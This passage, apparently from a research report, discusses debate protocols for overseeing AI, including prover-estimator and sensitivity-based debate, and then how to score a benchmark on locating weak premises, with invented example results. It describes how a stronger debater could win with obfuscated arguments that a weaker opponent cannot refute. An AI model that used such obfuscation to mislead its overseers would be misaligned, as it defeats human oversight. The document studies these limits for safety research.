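Barnes thinks this doesn't solve the original problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split up questions. She and Christiano had asked how to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

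Irving agreed with her and said he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau suggested that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew of the problem, since it shows that false arguments need not win. Both points seem right. The protocol protects against obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some good ones. The 2026 paper's title is unchanged, though its abstract describes only a way to "mitigate" the problem.

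Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many vague judgements. They suggest that debaters give mathematical claims to a computer proof checker and keep debate for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence. A proof checker would help with the composite number, but not with a cost model that depends on 100 estimates all being right.

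The protection also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. In the same discussion, Irving said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### A simpler protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a simpler job. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random for the next round, with a higher chance of picking parts that matter more to the conclusion. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

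In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in its favour. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she wrongly counted. Here ρ is 4. If Alice instead says 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper would remove the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

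With three rounds and a ρ of 4, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64 (1/4³). Repeating the debate 300 times would raise that to about 99%. By comparison, if Alice splits each claim into 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims.

The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. These guarantees hold for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the parts, not which part is false.

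None of this helps when an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right. Alice could split them into halves, which brings ρ down to 2 for each split, but reaching single steps takes seven rounds. Bob's guaranteed chance of catching the error is then 1/2⁷, or 1/128, which is no better than picking a step at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. This strengthens Barnes's objection, because cleverer debate rules alone won't solve the problem.

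### An experiment with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator, using questions about long reading passages. They started with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and also tried 3-billion and 8-billion versions. Larger models judged the final claims.

The training mostly failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's parts had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although it had access to the passage.

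Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. But their models were tiny by current standards and the debates were short, so the models may have lacked the ability to split and judge claims. The researchers also trained the estimator to match the larger models' judgements rather than to win the game. They had no set of arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether prover-estimator debate protects against obfuscation.

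## Scoring the answers, with a worked example

Suppose a test contains 200 arguments with five numbered premises each. In the 100 flawed arguments, independent raters agree that one premise is doubtful enough to justify rejecting the argument, and they find no such premise in the 100 sound ones. The model accepts or rejects each argument and picks one premise as the weakest. All the results of this test are invented.

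With plain wording, the model rejects 90 of the flawed arguments and 30 of the sound ones. Its verdicts are right in 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. The designers then reword the arguments persuasively without changing the premises and rerun the test. The table shows the results for the flawed arguments.

| Result | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90 | 70 |
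| Rejected, with the right premise named | 54 | 49 |
| Right premise, as a share of rejections | 60% | 70% |
| Right premise, as a share of all 100 | 54% | 49% |

### Why the main score counts every flawed argument

With persuasive wording, the model finds five fewer weak premises, even though the third row, the share of its rejections that name the right premise, goes up. The share rises because the model accepts 20 more flawed arguments, which removes many of the cases where it named the wrong premise from the calculation. A model that rejected only one flawed argument and named the right premise would score 100% on this measure.

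The main score should therefore be the share of all flawed arguments that the model rejects while naming the right premise. The choice of denominator also matters in real comparisons. Of the flawed mathematics solutions in Pandit and colleagues' results, o3 rejected 76% and named the first error in 47%, while GPT-5 Mini rejected 83% and named the first error in 46%. Dividing by rejections would give o3 62% and GPT-5 Mini 56%, a six-point lead that comes almost entirely from o3 rejecting fewer flawed solutions. The 62% and 56% are only illustrative, because the researchers used different prompts for verdicts and locations.

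The main score leaves out sound arguments, so the designers should also report the 30 that the model wrongly rejected. The ProcessBench formula combines the 70% of sound arguments accepted and the 54% of flaws located into a single score of 0.61.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that picks one of five premises at random is right 20% of the time. The usual correction sets this level to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

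corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies this formula to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. Designers can do the same if their arguments have different numbers of premises.

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes an older version of the correction from school exams, which subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With five options the fraction is a quarter, so 54 right and 36 wrong locations give 54 − 36/4 = 45, again half of 90. The idea is that the model knew 45 answers and guessed the other 45, getting 9 right by luck.

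In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) calls the assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". A model might rule out P1 and P4 and then guess among the remaining three premises, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The correction would then subtract too little for lucky guesses.

The same calculation for the persuasive wording gives 49 − 21/4, or about 44. So the model may have lost only about one location that it could find without guessing, and the rest of the five-point drop could come from making fewer guesses. The persuasive wording had a much clearer effect on its verdicts.

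A corrected score near 0 means the model does no better than picking premises at random. A score well below 0 means something, such as a provocative phrase, keeps drawing it to the wrong premise.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which model comes first. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares six ways of scoring multiple-choice tests, including penalties for guessing, on 31 models. Many of these scoring methods changed the ranking more than rephrasing the instructions did. Designers should choose the main score before they see any results.

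### Near ties, several right answers and no answer

In the bus argument, P5 has a weighted doubt of 0.30, P3 about 0.24 and P2 0.20. A model that names P3 makes a much smaller mistake than one that names P1. The designers could score each answer by dividing its weighted doubt by the highest weighted doubt, so that P5 earns 1 point, P3 0.79, P2 0.67, P4 0.20 and P1 0.12. Like the pairwise ranking error, this score penalises a model only slightly for confusing two nearly equal options.

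Partial credit also raises the score a model can expect from guessing. A random choice among these five premises earns 0.56 points on average, so a model that averaged 0.60 on arguments like this one would have a corrected score of about 0.1. If the designers instead accept two premises as fully correct, chance accuracy rises to 40%, and a score of 60% becomes 0.33 after correction.

Letting a model name several premises has a similar effect. *FLAWS* has 713 test cases, each a machine-learning paper with one planted error, and lets a model list up to ten suspect passages in order of importance. GPT-5's first passage contained the error in 9.0% of cases, and at least one of its ten did in 39.1%. The higher figure is useful to a reviewer with time to check ten passages, but only the first choice tests whether the model can find the weakest point. The benchmark also limits the length of each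 passage, so a model can't succeed by quoting most of the paper.

The model also needs a way to say that no single premise stands out. Under Frary's rule, this answer earns 0, a right premise earns 1 and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point. A pure guess among five premises then earns nothing on average:

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

If the model can rule out even one premise, a guess among the other four earns 1/16 of a point on average, so it should answer. The instructions need to explain these rules, or a cautious model will lose points by misunderstanding them.

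The right answer for some arguments should be "no single premise", such as when the raters found a tie, and giving it should then earn a full point. A model does badly if it gives this answer for most of the flawed arguments, or if it never gives it, even for ties.

Adding the option also changes the chance level. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) treats "none of the above" as one of five equally likely guesses. By the same method, five premises plus this option would make chance one in six. But a model that guesses only among the premises still has a one-in-five chance of being right on a flawed argument, so one in five is the safer figure.

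### Grading answers in the model's own words

If the model answers with a premise's number, a program can mark it. But designers also need to grade the unstated premises and reasons that the model gives in its own words. The answer key should list acceptable reasons for each argument and some tempting ones that don't count. For P3, "each driver carries fewer passengers an hour" and "the supporter gives no figures" would be acceptable, but "minibuses are uncomfortable" would not.

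An incomplete key makes grading too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked model graders on 624 answers to factual questions. When the grader had only a list of reference answers, it wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted five, mostly because the list was incomplete. Some graders could also reply "cannot judge", and 79% to 89% of the answers that got this reply were correct, so leaving them out would bias the score. People should read the rejected and undecided answers, add any good reasons to the key, and have every answer regraded.

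In-between grades such as "partial" were also among the least consistent when Feng and colleagues ran the same grader twice. Their grader chose from fixed categories, and a program then converted the choices into points, giving similar points to categories that are easy to confuse.

A grader may also ignore the key when its own answer is different. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told models to grade replies against the new key. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected replies that matched the new key. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the grader's own answer. A grader that would pick P2 as the weakest premise could therefore mark a model down for correctly answering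 P3.

Graders can also be too generous. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes model graders that gave too many points to plausible solutions to mathematics problems, in two cases even after naming the student's main error. The designers should therefore ask the grader a narrow question, such as whether the reply gives one of the listed reasons for doubting P3, instead of how good the reply is.

When the answer key is clear, model graders can agree closely with people. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a model grader and two people marked 400 short answers, and overall agreement between every pair was at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The two people agreed least, at 0.85, on a dataset with ambiguous reference answers. The automatic grading in *FLAWS* matched people's judgements in 246 of 253 cases, but these were the easier cases, because the researchers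 had left out 32 on which the people disagreed.

Designers should test the grader before relying on it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), people first rated a random tenth of the material, and GPT-4o graded the rest only after it met standards the researchers had set in advance. The human-rated sample should include enough right and wrong answers to measure how often the grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones.

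Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use such a sample to correct the score. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right locations and also 20% of wrong ones. If the true rate among the model's rejections is 60%, the grader will report

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65

The designers can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60

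The correction is itself uncertain, because the grader's error rates come from a sample. In one of the paper's examples, the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and people would need to grade about 200 answers to get an interval narrower than 10 points. The invented test has only 90 plain rejections to grade, so people might as well grade them all. A model grader becomes worthwhile when the designers test many models or use thousands of arguments.

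The grader's error rates may also differ between the two wordings. Suppose it makes no mistakes on the plain versions but accepts 7 of the 21 wrong locations on the persuasive ones, perhaps because those replies sound more confident. It would report totals of 54 for the plain versions and 56 for the persuasive ones, and persuasion would seem to help. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. The graders were much better at judging one model's biology answers than another's, and applying the same correction to both models put them in the wrong order with high confidence. Designers should check the grader separately for each wording and each model.

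### Comparing the wordings and choosing a sample size

With 90 rejections, the 60% has a 95% margin of about 10 points:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 90) ≈ 0.10

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. On the corrected scale, the margin around 0.50 is about 0.13.

The scores of 54 and 49 out of 100 come from the same arguments, so the designers should compare them one argument at a time. Here are two of the ways the results could overlap:

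| Right premise named in | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings | 45 | 29 |
| Plain wording only | 9 | 25 |
| Persuasive wording only | 4 | 20 |
| Neither | 42 | 26 |

Both columns have totals of 54 and 49. The stable model succeeds with one wording and fails with the other on 13 arguments, and the unstable model does so on 45. The unstable model's result is bad even though its totals are close, because its answers depend heavily on wording, which shouldn't matter. Testing a neutral paraphrase would show whether any rewording has this effect.

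For the stable model, the paired comparison gives a drop of 5 points with a margin of error of 7. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a margin of 14. Even with the smaller margin, the true change could be zero, so the test doesn't show that persuasion made the model worse at locating flaws. The fall in rejections from 90 to 70 is too large to be chance, regardless of how the two sets of results overlap.

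The designers can work out in advance how many arguments they need. The standard formula, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts to tests of language models, is in its simplest form

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference they want to detect and v is the variance of the difference between a model's two scores on the same argument. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For the stable model, v is 0.13 − 0.05², or about 0.13, and δ is 0.05. That requires about 400 flawed arguments, each in both wordings. With different arguments for each wording, the designers would need about 1,560 per wording.

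Several versions of one argument count as one argument, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that margins of error in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

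### Looking for shortcuts

A model could also score well by learning where flaws usually appear. In the mathematics solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, errors tended to come in the middle, so always blaming a middle step would probably beat random guessing. To check for this, designers can present each argument in five orders, so that each premise appears once in each position, and use the same orders for both wordings. Each premise must first make sense on its own. P2 of the bus argument begins "It fell because", which is unclear before P1. A model fails the check if it names the third premise far more than a fifth of the time, or if it often changes its answer when only the order changes.

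The weakest premise may also stand out by its length, since a planted flaw often needs an extra clause. If a rule that always picks the longest premise finds 50 of the 100 weak premises, the model's 54 is hardly better, and the designers should rewrite the arguments so that the premises are similar in length.

A second rule could pick the premise with the rarest words on average. The designers should check this rule separately on each wording, because jargon such as "demand-responsive microtransit" could reveal the answer if the persuasive version adds it only to P3. They should spread such phrases across all five premises.

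The designers could also show the model the premises without the conclusion. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that a test may contain shortcuts if a model beats chance after seeing only part of each question. Some success is legitimate here, because a premise can be doubtful whatever conclusion it supports. But if the model does just as well without the conclusion, the test isn't measuring whether the model understands how central each premise is to the argument.

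A human comparison group shows whether the task is reasonable. People who did not help write the labels should get the same versions, instructions and scoring as the model. If careful readers find only 25 of the 100 weak premises, the model's 54 may mean that it has learned the labellers' habits. If the readers mostly agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. Testing both experts and ordinary readers helps, since P3 may be obvious to a transport planner but to few other people.

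The comparison also needs enough items. In a study by Cooper and colleagues, several experts rated the same 52 critiques. Their first ratings had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, while GPT-5's ranking error was 0.068. But the margin of error for GPT-5's result was 0.07, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the experts were better.

Finally, the model may have seen the arguments in training, along with published objections to them. *FLAWS* reduces this risk by using papers first posted after January 2025, although one of the five models had training data up to March of that year. Designers can also write new arguments, keep them private, and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on published arguments of similar difficulty. If the model locates 80% of the flaws in the published arguments but only 54% in the new ones, it is probably remembering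 some of the answers.

They can also change a published argument so that a different premise becomes the weakest, as the year-long trial does for the bus argument. A model that still gives the old answer is probably repeating an objection to the published version.
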